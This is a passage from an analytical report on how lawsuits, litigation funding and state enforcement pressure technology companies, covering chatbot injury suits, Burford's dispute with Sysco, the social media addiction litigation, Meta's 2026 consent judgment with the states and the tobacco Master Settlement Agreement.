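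Similar accusations are still common. In May 2026, lawyers for 13 cancer patients objected to a proposed $7.25 billion settlement over the weedkiller Roundup. They alleged that its maker, Bayer, had colluded with class lawyers who stood to receive $675 million. The objectors' firms also have clients and fees to protect, so readers should be as sceptical of their allegation as of the settlement.

*Exploding the Class Action Agency Costs Myth* (Gilles and Friedman, 2006) defends entrepreneurial lawyers as socially useful. *It's Good to Have the "Haves" on Your Side* (Bradt and Rave, 2019) argues that plaintiffs benefit from having lawyers who know the system as well as the company's lawyers do. Paying lawyers by the hour also has a flaw, because it rewards delay, and the judge Frank Easterbrook thought that imperfectly aligned interests were better than the outright conflict hourly pay can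 create. Coffee himself has since written a book that, according to Law & Liberty's *Can the Rule of Law Afford the Private Attorney General?*, aims to rehabilitate private enforcement.

When a lawyer settles early and cheaply, or trades away a useful term on the developer's conduct, the developer has less reason to change. How the lawyer and the family split the money matters less for regulation, because the developer pays the same amount either way.

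### Suing for reputation, belief or a precedent

Firms sometimes file cases that the formula would reject. Edelson says that the difficulty of valuing untested cases attracts him, and that he wants to look back and know that things happened because of his firm. Michael Canty, a partner at another plaintiff firm, says in Labaton Keller Sucharow's *The Recorder Interviews Partners Carol C. Villegas and Michael P. Canty* (2025) that if Congress will not regulate chatbots, lawyers will litigate instead. There is no reason to doubt their sincerity, but such interviews also help advertise their firms.

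Some of this is long-term profit. A firm that loses $0.5 million on the invented death case may learn how the model works, find the right experts and become the firm that other families call. If that saved it $1 million on a group of suits starting three years later, the saving would be worth $0.58 million today, slightly more than the loss. Edelson makes the same argument about the $1.5 billion copyright settlement with Anthropic, which he says created a framework that will make later copyright cases much easier. He also expects an untested case to frighten the defendant more than an ordinary one, since losing the first trial over a teenager's suicide could affect every similar claim. That fear would raise what OpenAI might pay to settle, so it should be counted in D.

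A firm's beliefs probably affect which cases it takes when V is close to zero, but they do not seem to change the general type of case. The injury suits that Edelson PC lists among its AI cases concern suicides, a murder, stalking and a school shooting, and the defendants are OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. A firm guided by the formula alone could have chosen the same cases. The clearest exception is Edelson's work for the American Civil Liberties Union against the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Edelson reports that the case led to a court order barring Clearview from selling its product to private companies nationwide, and does not mention damages.

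Nonprofit litigators challenge the idea that expected profit determines which cases are brought, because they can sue without expecting to make money. Tech Justice Law, a nonprofit run by Meetali Jain, filed the first chatbot wrongful death suit against Character.AI in 2024. Hundreds of people then wrote to Jain about their own experiences. Dreyer reports that the organisation has joined nearly half of the consolidated ChatGPT suits, often alongside the Social Media Victims Law Center, a plaintiff firm. A nonprofit like this can take an early case that looks too uncertain for a firm and, if it goes well, raise everyone's estimate of the chance of winning similar cases.

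When a nonprofit shares a case with a contingency-fee firm, the case usually has to make financial sense for the firm too, which requires an injured client and a defendant who can pay. Without such a firm, a nonprofit can sue over a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, as four nonprofits did in San Francisco in November, but it still has to cover the cost of the case. At a hypothetical $1.5 million a case, a nonprofit with $6 million a year for litigation could start four such cases a year, and winning them would bring in no fees to pay for more.

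## Outside investors in lawsuits and how much control they have

Few plaintiff firms have $10 million of their own to spend on a case like the hypothetical one with a thousand injury claims, so some raise the money from a funder. The funding terms affect how many people the firm can represent and sometimes who decides when the case ends.

### What the investor buys

The simplest contract covers a single case. Suppose a publisher sues an AI developer for copying its books, and a funder agrees to pay $4 million in expenses, in installments as the case reaches each stage. If the suit fails, the publisher owes the funder nothing. If it succeeds, the funder gets its $4 million back plus $8 million, the law firm takes a third of the whole recovery, and the publisher keeps the rest.

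| Recovery | Funder | Law firm | Client |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24 million | $12 million | $8 million | $4 million |
| $36 million | $12 million | $12 million | $12 million |
| $60 million | $12 million | $20 million | $28 million |

If the developer offers $24 million, the funder should want to accept, because it can never get more than $12 million. The publisher would keep only a sixth of the money and might prefer a trial. If the contract gave the funder a percentage instead, the funder would have a reason to hold out for more.

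In injury cases the funder usually contracts with the law firm, which repays it out of the fee. A funder that put $10 million into only the thousand claims would need about $100 million from a win, assuming a 30% chance of success, a six-year wait and a required return of 20% a year. The firm would pay that out of its $175 million fee and keep about $75 million, while the clients would receive the other $325 million of the $500 million recovery.

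The firm could borrow more cheaply against its whole set of cases. Fees from any of them can repay the loan, so a firm with a steady income from car accident cases offers good security. At 15% interest, it would owe about $23 million after six years instead of $100 million, but it would owe that even if all thousand claims failed. The lender also has less reason to examine any one case, so the firm still decides whom to sue. *Litigation finance in 2025* (Wooff, 2025) reports that funders have been moving from single cases towards portfolios and credit-style deals, partly because cases were lasting far longer than they expected.

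Some investors avoid the risk of losing a case by waiting until it settles. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Unit Wades Into Legal Funding* (2026) reports that in March 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management arm advanced money to two mass-tort firms that had settled cases and were waiting for their fees. The money came too late to influence those cases, but it may help the firms start new ones sooner.

Funding can also pay for advertising to find clients. In the hypothetical group of claims, most of the costs are fixed, so each extra claim adds about $17,600 in expected fees at today's value. If $1 million of advertising brought in clients at $5,000 each, the 200 new claims would be worth about $3.5 million to the firm. Advertising probably increases the pressure on a developer more than the other uses of funding do, because it directly raises the number of claims. It can also attract weak claims, which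 funders have some interest in screening out. Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Disrupting Mass Torts With the Promise of Lower Costs* (2026) describes an AI tool, running partly on Google's Gemini, that the funder Mustang Litigation Funding uses to review and select cases.

Other companies advance cash to the plaintiffs themselves. On its marketing page *Social Media Harm Lawsuits & How Pre-Settlement Funding Can Help*, USClaims offers these advances to people suing social media companies. An advance can help a family wait for a better settlement offer, but repaying it reduces the amount they keep.

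### How much money there is

The best figures for the American market come from Westfleet Advisors, which helps lawyers and companies find funding. In its latest report, Westfleet counted 39 funders that made $2.8 billion of new deals in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big LitFi Report Is a Bit Skinnier This Year* (2026). That total was up 23% after two years of decline, according to Risk & Insurance's *Litigation Finance Capital Commitments Rebound 23% After Two-Year Contraction*. The funders supply these numbers themselves, anonymously.

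The figures also leave out much of the funding that matters most for injury suits. Bloomberg Law's *Litigation Finance’s New Money Fades in ‘Tight’ Capital Market* notes that Westfleet's data exclude funders that specialise in financing mass-tort firms and those that advance money to consumers. Among the deals Westfleet counted, the average in 2024 was $6.6 million for a single case and $16.5 million for a portfolio.

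The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) gives a much larger figure, a global market of about $39 billion, without citing a source. The Chamber represents companies that funded plaintiffs sue, so it benefits if the industry looks enormous. Westfleet's business depends on funding, so it has the opposite incentive. It used to publish the total assets American funders managed, which it put at $16.1 billion in 2024, but it stopped this year, saying people had misused such totals in policy debates. Both kinds of figure can be accurate, since one measures a year's new deals and the other measures everything the funders manage.

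Even on the smaller figure, a lack of money does not explain why a particular AI harm goes without a lawsuit, since one percent of the value of the 2025 deals would pay for almost three groups of claims like the hypothetical one.

### From social media to chatbots

The best-documented link between funders and technology injury cases involves the Social Media Victims Law Center, one of the firms behind the consolidated ChatGPT suits. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Litigation Funder* (2026) reports that, according to public records, the firm has had a funding arrangement with Flashlight Capital since June 2024. By March 2026 the firm represented more than 1,200 parties in the social media cases, including the plaintiff in the first trial against Meta and YouTube.

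Flashlight, which belongs to the Connecticut funder TRGP Capital, aims to combine profit with social benefit. TRGP's founder, Michael Rozen, said in 2024 that Flashlight would take a smaller share of awards than other funders and accept riskier, less lucrative cases. Flashlight was then trying to raise $250 million.

Most other funders seem to have waited. Steve Nober, whose marketing company began advertising for social media plaintiffs in 2021, said in March 2026 that he had not yet seen much funder involvement. Martin Shellist of Virage Capital Management, which had no stake in the social media cases, told Bloomberg Law that before investing he looks for established liability, legal theories that are gaining traction, a record of which cases win and lose, and the beginnings of settlements. He guessed that the social media litigation would take five to eight years to settle fully. The Section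 230 shield for online services had also put investors off.

Jacob Malherbe, who runs an advertising agency for mass-tort firms, saw interest spike in January 2026, when Snap and TikTok settled with the plaintiff in the first case. He said internal documents from discovery had already persuaded some sceptics. His business gives him a reason to exaggerate, but his account fits the arithmetic. If early results doubled the chance of winning the thousand claims to 60% and cut the wait to four years, the funder would need about $35 million from a win instead of $100 million.

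Funders therefore tend to expand litigation that someone else has already shown to be promising. A plaintiff firm usually has to bring the first case with its own money, unless a nonprofit or an investor like Flashlight helps. This makes funding a poor way to fill the gaps left when firms choose cases by expected profit. Most funders avoid harms that have never produced a successful suit, and they have no more reason than a law firm to back a case over a near miss.

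Flashlight's money may well be helping to pay for suits against AI developers. The Social Media Victims Law Center advertises itself as a firm for families harmed by social media and AI, and outside money for its social media cases frees its own money for its AI cases. This is an inference, since no public document appears to show that the arrangement covers the chatbot cases, and Flashlight declined to comment on the social media ones.

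In the copyright cases, outside investors could also own part of ClaimsHero, an Arizona law firm, because Arizona, unlike most states, lets people who are not lawyers own law firms. Press reports do not name any such investors. ClaimsHero recruited authors to leave Anthropic's settlement in the hope of winning more in a separate suit. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* says that six authors sued in December 2025 as a result, and that the firm's leaders do not appear to have law degrees.

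They also do not seem to name a funder behind any other suit against an AI developer. This is only weak evidence that no such funder exists, because most courts do not make plaintiffs reveal their funding. When a lender files a public notice of its claim on a law firm's assets, the notice usually lists the lender and the firm but not the amount or the cases.

### A funder that refused to settle

Sysco, a large food distributor, joined a group of price-fixing suits against chicken producers in 2018 and later brought similar claims over beef, pork and turkey. Burford Capital, one of the largest funders, invested more than $140 million in these claims. According to Troutman Pepper (2024), the contract barred Sysco from accepting a settlement without Burford's written consent, which Burford could not unreasonably withhold.

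In 2022 Sysco negotiated a $50 million settlement with the meat company Pilgrim's Pride. Sysco's litigation funder, Burford, objected to this and other deals because it thought the amounts were too low. Sysco came to believe that its own lawyers, who also worked for Burford on other matters, had advised Burford to refuse. The two companies went to arbitration and settled their dispute in June 2023, when Sysco transferred its claims to a Burford affiliate, Carina Ventures, which in effect made the funder the plaintiff.

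Courts disagreed about whether Burford's affiliate Carina could take over Sysco's lawsuits. In February 2024, a federal judge in Minnesota refused to let Carina take over the beef and pork claims, reasoning that Burford's pursuit of a return would hinder settlement. A month later, a judge in Chicago let Carina take over the chicken claims. Bloomberg Law's *Burford Notches Win in Quest to Take Over Sysco Chicken Lawsuits* (2024) reports that he called such transfers "a fact of modern litigation".

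In February 2026 the appeals court in Chicago ruled for Burford's affiliate, Carina, finding that Sysco and Pilgrim's had never reached a binding agreement, so Carina could continue. In a separate opinion, Judge Nancy Maldonado criticised the funder for "aggressively interfering with, and exerting control over, ongoing litigation", according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *A Litigation Funding Postmortem*. The victory may be expensive. Poultry Producer's *Appeals Court Rejects Enforcement of $50 Million Settlement in Broiler Price-Fixing Case* says that Carina must set aside $50 million for return to Pilgrim's, which has meanwhile persuaded the trial court in Minnesota to reject the related beef and pork claims.

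Funders say that they don't control the suits they finance, according to a letter quoted in IPWatchdog's *Legal Groups Push for Mandatory Disclosure of Litigation Funders* (2026). The letter is by their opponents, who want to hold them to that claim. It can't be true of every funder, because Burford, which invested $140 million in Sysco's suits, had the power to refuse settlements and used it. But Sysco is a huge company that negotiated its contract with expert help, and an investment of that size in one plaintiff is very different from a loan to an injury firm. Many funders may leave decisions to the lawyers. State law discourages funders from taking control, since a legal scholar quoted by Miller and colleagues thinks every state would object to a contract that let a funder control settlement.

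There is little systematic evidence on how often funders interfere in lawsuits. According to Dechert (2025), Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of corporations and defence law firms, analysed nine publicly available funding contracts and concluded that funding can significantly affect decisions in a case. The contracts can show what powers some funders obtain, but not how often funders use them. They are also unlikely to be typical, because a funding contract often becomes public only after the parties have quarrelled. The coalition wants a disclosure rule, so it had a reason to look for evidence of interference.

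Court records probably also overrepresent funders that hold out for more money. Burford did so, as did a British funder that in 2025 challenged a settlement with Mastercard worth only 2% of the estimated damages. A funder that privately urged a law firm to settle quickly would leave no court record of it.

A funder's power to refuse settlements matters for AI because the funder earns nothing from terms that require a developer to change its conduct. Suppose a developer offers injured users either $55 million or $50 million plus independent safety tests for its chatbot. A funder paid a percentage of the settlement would prefer the first offer, and a consent clause like Burford's might let it block the second. No documented case of this is known. A funder that insisted on more money could also keep a developer under pressure for longer, but the final settlement would be unlikely to include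 a safety rule unless someone else demanded one.

### The rules in late 2026

No federal rule requires plaintiffs in every court to disclose their funding. More than 100 companies, including Google, Meta and Amazon, asked for one in October 2024, according to CLM, an insurance industry association. The committee of judges, lawyers and professors that drafts the rules for federal civil cases then set up a group to study the question. Law360's *Big Biz Coalition Backs Litigation Funding Disclosure Rule* reports that Anthropic joined Amazon, Walmart and the insurer Chubb in a similar request in September 2026, arguing that the lack of rules lets funders operate "in the shadows". At least one leading AI developer therefore considers litigation funding worth lobbying about, although this does not show that any funder has backed a suit against it.

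The committee had not proposed a rule when it met again on 21 October. Hemenway (2026), in *Senator Grassley Adds to Fight for Federal TPLF Disclosure*, reports that members doubt whether one rule could cover every type of funding in a fast-changing industry. Funders argue that disclosure would start new disputes and delay cases. Disclosure could also show a defendant how long the other side can afford to fight, which would help a developer decide whether to settle.

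Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wants Congress to require disclosure of outside funding in class actions, multidistrict litigation and other large cases. A broader bill in the House stalled in January after members of both parties objected. A third bill covers only foreign funding. It would make parties in federal court disclose such funding and would ban foreign governments from secretly financing suits against American companies. A House committee approved it in November 2025, but the full House had still not voted on it a year later.

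Grassley says that foreign investors use litigation funding to learn trade secrets through discovery. That would be more alarming in a suit against an AI developer than in one about chicken prices, because discovery can include safety tests and engineering records. But the danger depends on whether the funder sees the documents, and judges can restrict access to them. A ban on funding by foreign governments would address the danger more directly than a general disclosure rule, under which defendants would mostly learn about ordinary American investors.

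A tax could do more to reduce funding than any of these bills. In 2025 Senator Thom Tillis proposed taxing funders' profits, and Republicans included a tax of nearly 40% in that year's large budget bill. The Senate removed it under the Byrd Rule, which bars measures that are not mainly about the budget from such bills. The idea returned in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that funders were a "malignancy", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on Third-Party Litigation Funding* (2026). The Chamber praised his willingness to act.

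Such a tax would fall hardest on uncertain cases, because funders need the largest profits from a win in those cases. If the funder of the thousand claims had previously paid no tax, a 40% rate with no deduction for losing cases would raise the payment it needs from $100 million to about $159 million, leaving the firm only $16 million of its fee.

States have moved faster than Congress. Miller and colleagues, who defend companies against funded suits, counted ten states with litigation-funding laws by May 2026. West Virginia, Wisconsin, Kansas and Arizona require disclosure, while several others only let the defendant request it. Montana limits funders to 25% of the recovery and bans them from controlling the case, and Georgia bars funders tied to foreign adversaries. Ohio has since passed a law that gives its attorney general a role in reviewing funding contracts but does not require general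 disclosure in court, according to Fisher (2026), in *New Ohio law has AG reviewing litigation-funding contracts*.

California, where a judge is handling the consolidated ChatGPT suits, is not among the ten states. State disclosure laws also do not govern federal courts, and some federal judges refuse to order disclosure unless the funding bears on a particular claim or defence. In June 2025, a federal judge in northern California denied Apple's request for disclosure of its opponent's funding, which Apple wanted to use to rebut the idea that a small company was fighting a giant.

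## How the social media cases turned thousands of claims into product changes

Plaintiff firms and funders invest in large groups of claims because they think a company can ignore one lawsuit but not several thousand. The litigation over social media and teenagers' mental health is the closest test of that idea for AI. Legal marketing companies were advertising for clients by 2021, and the number of suits has since passed 6,000. In August 2026 Meta accepted a court order that limits how long teenagers can spend on Facebook and Instagram.

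### How volume becomes pressure

Families often join this kind of litigation by answering an advertisement. One example is Levine's (2026) web page, *Social Media Addiction Lawsuit October 2026*, which explains who qualifies, describes the claims as time-sensitive and invites readers to submit a form. Its search keywords include "Meta 17 billion settlement claim form", although that money goes to state governments. A well-known settlement can therefore help recruit plaintiffs who will receive no money from it. Levine counted 3,824 cases still pending on 1 October, five weeks after Meta's deal with the states.

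The suits go to one of two judges. More than 3,000 are in a coordinated proceeding in California and more than 3,000 are in a federal proceeding, according to *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026). In each proceeding, a few lead firms question the executives, hire the experts and argue the motions for all the plaintiffs. The fees for this shared work, called common-benefit fees, usually come out of every recovery. A firm with ten clients can therefore join for little more than the cost of finding them, while the defendants have to investigate all ten claims.

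Bellwether trials set a price for the remaining claims, so losing one can cost a company far more than the jury's award. Suppose a company faces 3,000 similar claims and is about to try one that could cost it $6 million. If losing would add $100,000 to the average cost of resolving the others, the total cost of the loss would be about $306 million.

Even a company that doesn't mind risk can sensibly pay more to settle a bellwether case than the case is worth alone, because a loss at trial would raise the price of the other claims by more than a win should lower it. After a loss, the next round of advertisements brings in new clients. A win does not bind the remaining plaintiffs, who can try again with a better case. Either result also makes internal documents public.

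### Suing over the design

None of this would have worked if judges had dismissed the suits at the start. Section 230, which generally shields platforms from liability for what users post, was the main danger because a teenager's feed consists largely of other people's posts. The plaintiffs therefore sued over how the companies had built their apps.

A federal appeals court had opened this route in 2021, in *Lemmon v. Snap*. Three young men died in a high-speed car crash shortly after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. The parents of two of them claimed that the filter encouraged reckless driving. The court held that Section 230 did not block the claim, because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product rather than as the publisher of users' messages, and Snap could have removed the filter without altering anyone's posts.

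The judges in the social media cases accepted parts of this argument. In October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles let negligence claims go ahead but rejected the product liability claims. A month later Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who runs the federal proceeding in Oakland, considered each alleged defect separately. She allowed claims over weak parental controls and age checks, for example, but held that Section 230 barred a claim over endless feeds.

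Kuhl's ruling is useful to people suing OpenAI, which argues that ChatGPT is not a product. The social media companies had some success with a similar argument in Los Angeles but still faced a jury, because the plaintiffs had also claimed negligence.

### One verdict and a run of settlements

The first Los Angeles bellwether trial began in early 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to social media apps as a child. Snap and TikTok had already settled with her. In March the jury found Meta and Google liable and awarded her $6 million. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

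No other individual case in the Los Angeles group had reached a verdict by early November. In July, TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled with the next plaintiff, a teenager from Florida, who then dropped her case against Meta. Two more teenagers, Kadence from Mississippi and Shawna from Illinois, were due to go to trial together in the autumn. TikTok and YouTube settled weeks before the trial, Meta a few days before, and Snap on the Monday of the week opening statements were due. The terms of those last settlements are secret.

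Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted by Bansal, complains that settlements like these defeat the purpose of a bellwether, since nobody learns what a jury would have decided. The defendants may have settled partly for that reason. The only public figure for what an injured teenager's claim is worth remains the $6 million awarded to K.G.M., which an appeals court could still overturn.

The best public evidence of what a private settlement contains comes from the Breathitt County school district in Kentucky. The district wanted more than $60 million for mental health programmes and lessons about the dangers of social media, and its suit was due to be the first school case to reach trial, on 15 June. Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026) reported that Meta settled on 21 May, after the other three companies. The Next Web's *Social media companies paid a school district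 more than its annual budget* gives the settlement figures, which had to be disclosed under Kentucky's open records law.

| Company | Payment | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $9 million | None |
| Snap | $8 million | None |
| TikTok | $8 million | None |
| YouTube | Just over $2 million | Training to help teachers use its videos in class |

The total of $27 million exceeded the district's annual budget of about $25 million, so the companies clearly felt some pressure. But the district had sued over addictive design, and it did not obtain design changes to any app. The only promise about future conduct was that YouTube would help teachers use its platform.

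The Next Web's estimate of $35 billion, which multiplies $27 million by the 1,300 or so other districts with similar suits, is a poor forecast because districts differ enormously in size and the companies probably paid extra to avoid the first trial. Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of $400 billion for the companies' total potential liability is even further from anything they have agreed to pay. Still, a defendant can't rule out a very large bill while so many cases are open. The lawyers who settled for Breathitt County said they would keep pursuing the claims of the remaining 1,200 districts, according to Legal Reader, and the next school trial is due in Tucson in February 2027.

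### What the states got from Meta

The product changes came from the state attorneys general. They sued Meta in October 2023, accusing it of deceiving the public about its apps' risks, using features that induce compulsive use, and collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. A trial of four states' claims opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and the states sought roughly $200 billion in penalties. Meta settled on 26 August without admitting wrongdoing.

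JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories as parties to the main agreement, which caps Meta's payments at $17.1 billion. A separate deal with Texas adds more than $1 billion. The Alabama Attorney General called the main agreement the largest state consumer protection settlement outside tobacco. Only about $12 billion of the $17.1 billion, or 70%, is guaranteed. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that states can spend this money on projects such as after-school programmes and youth mental health services.

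The consent judgment, a settlement that a judge has turned into a court order, also binds Meta to a list of conduct terms for users aged 13 to 17:

- A combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram. In its announcement, Meta (2026) describes its daily limits as ones that teens can't turn off.
- A block on both apps from midnight to 6 a.m., which applies by default.
- No push notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days, unless a supervising parent changes the setting.
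- Hidden counts of likes and reactions, again unless a parent decides otherwise.
- A ban on filters that imitate the results of cosmetic surgery.
- The option of a chronological feed that Meta does not personalise.
- More parental controls, and prompts that encourage users to take a break.

Within a year, Meta must also be able to distinguish between children under 13, teenagers and adults with a required level of accuracy. Otherwise, a teenager could avoid every other rule by claiming to be 25.

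An independent auditor will check compliance. Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices must both approve the auditor, who can interview staff, examine raw data and internal documents, and report concerns directly to the states. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents and researchers may therefore never learn whether the changes worked.

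The remaining $5 billion or so depends on whether Meta's competitors accept equivalent rules. Calvert names Google and TikTok as those competitors, while Bansal and Hendrix also include Snap. They can accept the rules by settling with the states, coming under a law that imposes the same duties, or complying voluntarily and verifiably. Meta would then pay more, lengthen its night-time block and tighten its daily limit. If a state gives a rival a better deal, Meta can claim the same terms from that state. A new app could also undo the industry-wide arrangement if it had at least 5 million teenage users and users spent half an hour a day on it over four months.

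These clauses help explain one criticism that Calvert reports, "regulatory capture via litigation". Meta privately helped write rules that it now wants its competitors to follow. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reports that the two sides negotiated for more than two years and that the judge entered the order on the day they announced it. The public had no opportunity to comment between the announcement and the order.

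The states that settled with Meta may have given up larger awards, judging by New Mexico, which sued on its own. TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* reports that a jury there deliberated for one day, found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its apps for children, and ordered it to pay $375 million. Tech Policy Press reported in August that a court in the state had also ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harms to young people, a typical remedy for a public nuisance. The two sums total $942 million for a small state, whereas the guaranteed payments in the national settlement average about $235 million for each of the 51 states and territories. But Meta said it would appeal the verdict, and the states that settled already have a binding order.

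### How much credit the private suits deserve

Thousands of private claims and a coalition of states put pressure on Meta at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The private suits produced the K.G.M. verdict five months before the settlement and gave Meta a reason to fear more trials. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thinks Meta was partly trying to "stop the bleeding" from the huge number of suits against it, but he doubts the settlement will do that. It leaves the private claims untouched, and The Information's *Meta’s Settlement Ends One Big Battle But the Wider Legal War Looms* reports that other lawyers also doubt it will help Meta against them.

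The states' claims were probably the larger threat. Their $200 billion demand is more than 33,000 times the K.G.M. verdict. They could also ask the court to order product changes, whereas a change such as a time limit produces no money for a contingency-fee lawyer to share. James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media credits the changes to evidence emerging at the trial and a bill pending in California, neither of which came from an individual's injury claim.

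The social media litigation supports the idea that lawsuits can create pressure a company can't ignore. It gives much weaker support to the idea that private firms can turn that pressure into safer products by themselves, because the one private settlement whose terms are known in detail produced money rather than product changes.

### Whether the pressure follows the harm

Companies complain that mass torts let in thousands of weak claims because nobody examines most of them before a settlement. The mass diagnoses in the silica litigation show that this can happen, but there is no comparable finding about the social media cases. The Florida teenager's decision to drop her claim against Meta doesn't prove that it was weak, since three other companies had already paid her. Courts can require plaintiffs to produce basic evidence early. A federal rule, Rule 16.1, prompts judges to consider how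 and when the parties in multidistrict cases should do this, but it took effect in December 2025, three years after the federal social media proceeding began.

Even if every claim is honest, the number of claims is a poor measure of how dangerous a product is. An app with 20 million teenage users would face 6,000 claims if just three in every 10,000 users sued, while a much more dangerous app with 20,000 users would face that many only if 30% of them sued. Pressure from the number of claims therefore falls mainly on companies with huge numbers of users, such as the largest chatbot developers.

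Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks the social media companies have decent defences, especially on causation, but says "they're settling even cases they might win" because they fear a massive verdict. Sarah Gardner, a supporter of the plaintiffs who co-founded the child safety group Heat Initiative, believes Snap settled to keep damaging internal documents from the public. Both explanations could be true. Juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico heard the evidence and found against the companies, which suggests that the volume of claims was not the only pressure on them. But two verdicts are a small sample, and both face appeals.

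The science is less settled than the verdicts suggest. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research and concluded that it did not show social media causing population-wide changes in adolescents' health. Some stronger evidence of harm comes from the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, who compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times. They found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived, relative to students at colleges that did not have it yet. But they studied college students in the mid-2000s, who used a far simpler product than Instagram.

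Plaintiffs can answer that a jury decides whether an app probably harmed one person, and it may have done so even if its average effect is small. The states had an even easier task because they could win on deception by showing that Meta misled the public about risks, without proving that Instagram had made any particular teenager depressed. That makes deception a powerful claim, but it also lets a state win product changes without showing that they will help.

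Several critics doubt that these changes will help enough. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, points out that the settlement does not address infinite scroll, the kind of endless feed that Gonzalez Rogers had earlier protected from private claims. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) argues that the data practices behind the harms also need attention. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader who testified for the states, wants obligations tied to results, with someone other than Meta measuring how much harm teenagers experience. The current order mostly specifies which features Meta must change, so Meta could comply fully without improving anyone's mental health if teenagers moved their two lost hours to TikTok.

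Critics also say that Meta paid too little. Its revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, so even the full $17.1 billion, spread evenly over ten years, would be about three days' revenue a year. Steyer replies that the settlement proves that "the prospect of paying real money works", and Meta did face penalties of about a year's revenue at trial. The conduct terms may cost it more than the payments, since a teenager who now spends three hours a day on Instagram will see a third fewer advertisements. Meta's eagerness to bind its competitors suggests that it takes that loss seriously.

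King thinks the settlement puts AI developers on notice that they will not get five to seven years to work out how to protect children. Lawyers can move faster the second time, because they can reuse the legal arguments and many of the experts. But the states took 34 months to get from complaint to settlement with Meta. At that pace, a suit over a chatbot filed in December 2026 would end in October 2029, probably long after the developer had replaced the model.

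## What the tobacco and opioid settlements changed

The states obtained a binding order against Meta in under three years. Smokers sued cigarette companies for about forty years without one lasting win, and the first private suits over opioid painkillers mostly failed too. Both campaigns produced enormous settlements only after governments became the plaintiffs, usually represented by contingency-fee lawyers. Enough time has passed since those settlements to examine whether people's health improved, but it is too early to do so for Meta's.

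### From smokers' suits to state suits

By the mid-1950s lung cancer was killing more than 25,000 Americans a year, and studies attributed well over half of the deaths among men to cigarettes. *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation* (Engstrom and Rabin, 2021) explains that the tobacco companies saw how large their liability could become and resolved never to settle. Smokers and their families filed hundreds of suits between 1954 and the early 1990s. About two dozen reached trial, and the few verdicts for plaintiffs did not stand.

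The tobacco companies made smokers' lawsuits too expensive to bring. An industry lawyer, paraphrasing General Patton, wrote that the companies had won "by making that other son-of-a-bitch spend all of his" money. Defence lawyers questioned plaintiffs' neighbours, former spouses and childhood friends. They questioned Rose Cipollone, the plaintiff in one of the best-known cases, for four days, and asked her whether she bit her fingernails. Judges often barred plaintiffs' lawyers from sharing the documents they obtained, so each new lawyer had to pay for the same work again. A firm that chose cases by expected profit would have declined nearly all of these lawsuits, however good the science was.

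The tobacco companies also argued that the smoker had known the risk and smoked anyway, a defence called assumption of risk, while denying that smoking caused cancer.

In the mid-1990s Mississippi and then other states sued tobacco companies for what the states had spent treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Unlike the smokers, the states had never chosen to take the risk of smoking. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that states also asked their legislatures and courts to abolish the assumption-of-risk defence retroactively. The states also wanted to prove causation with statistics about smokers in general instead of evidence about each patient.

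The companies could have replied that smokers who die early save governments money on pensions and nursing homes. Viscusi and Hersch cite Viscusi's own estimate that these savings exceeded the medical costs. Mississippi attacked the argument before any company had made it, calling it "akin to robbing the graves of Mississippi smokers".

No state's case reached a verdict, and Viscusi and Hersch think the companies might well have won. But investors expected a settlement to remove the legal threat. Four states settled separately for a total of $36.8 billion, and in November 1998 the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement. The agreement covered only the states' claims, and individual smokers then began to win cases, some with huge punitive damages.

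### A tax with advertising rules attached

Under the agreement, the companies pay the 46 states every year indefinitely. The base payment is $4.5 billion for 2000, rising to $9 billion a year from 2018, adjusted for inflation and the number of cigarettes sold (Idaho Attorney General, 2018). Together with the four earlier deals, payments for the first 25 years come to about $250 billion. Viscusi and Hersch calculate that the payments worked like a tax of about 40 cents a pack.

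A company that owes a fixed $4 million has no reason to change its prices, because selling one pack fewer does not reduce the debt. If it instead owes 40 cents a pack and sells 10 million packs, it still owes $4 million, but each pack costs 40 cents more to sell. It will probably raise the price, and some people will smoke less. The drawback is that a per-pack payment has little to do with past wrongdoing. Viscusi and Hersch object that a new company selling a perfectly safe cigarette would owe as much per pack as one that had deceived smokers for decades.

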